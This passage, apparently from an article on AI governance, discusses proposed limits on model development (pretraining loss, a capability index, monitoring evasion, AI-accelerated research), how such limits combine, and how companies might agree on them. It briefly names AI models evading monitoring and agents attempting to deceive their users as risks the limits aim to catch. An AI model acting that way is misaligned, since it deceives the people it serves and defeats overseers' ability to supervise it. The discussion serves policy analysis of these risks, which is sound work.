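| Pretraining loss | A stronger base model | Before training, by forecast |
| Capability of the finished model | Gains from post-training | After post-training, or roughly beforehand |
| Ability to evade monitoring | Models that people can no longer supervise | After tests on the model |
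| Speed-up of AI research | AI that helps to build its successors | After staff have used the model for some time |

The simplest way to combine the limits is to stop when a model crosses any one of them. With a loss limit of 0.89 and an index limit of 145, GPT-4.5 would have crossed the loss limit and o3 the index limit, while GPT-4o and o1 would have stayed within both. OpenAI could have known before training GPT-4.5 that it would cross the loss limit, but would have learned that o3 crossed the index limit only from tests during or after post-training. The combined rule therefore covers more of the danger than a loss limit alone, but gives less warning of the dangers that only the index limit catches.

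The companies would still need to agree on the limits, the test text and what counts as reaching the milestone. "Better monitoring than today" could mean catching 90% of an agent's attempts to deceive its users or 99.9%, and the company that wanted to train the next model would have a reason to prefer the easier target. Larsen and colleagues point out that Pachocki does not say who would judge such questions.

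OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes for an agreement across the field. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that companies had already promised to develop safety standards under the White House Accords, and that discussing loss could help. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI, according to oaoage. Sharing data would help build a common measure, but a company that stops at a limit still risks losing ground to any competitor that has not agreed to it.

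The proposals must also specify whether a limit applies when a company trains a model or only when it releases one. Anthropic's November model was already more capable than anything the company had released, and a company can use an unreleased model to speed up AI research. To prevent that, the limit would have to cover training, and someone outside the company would need access to its unreleased models.
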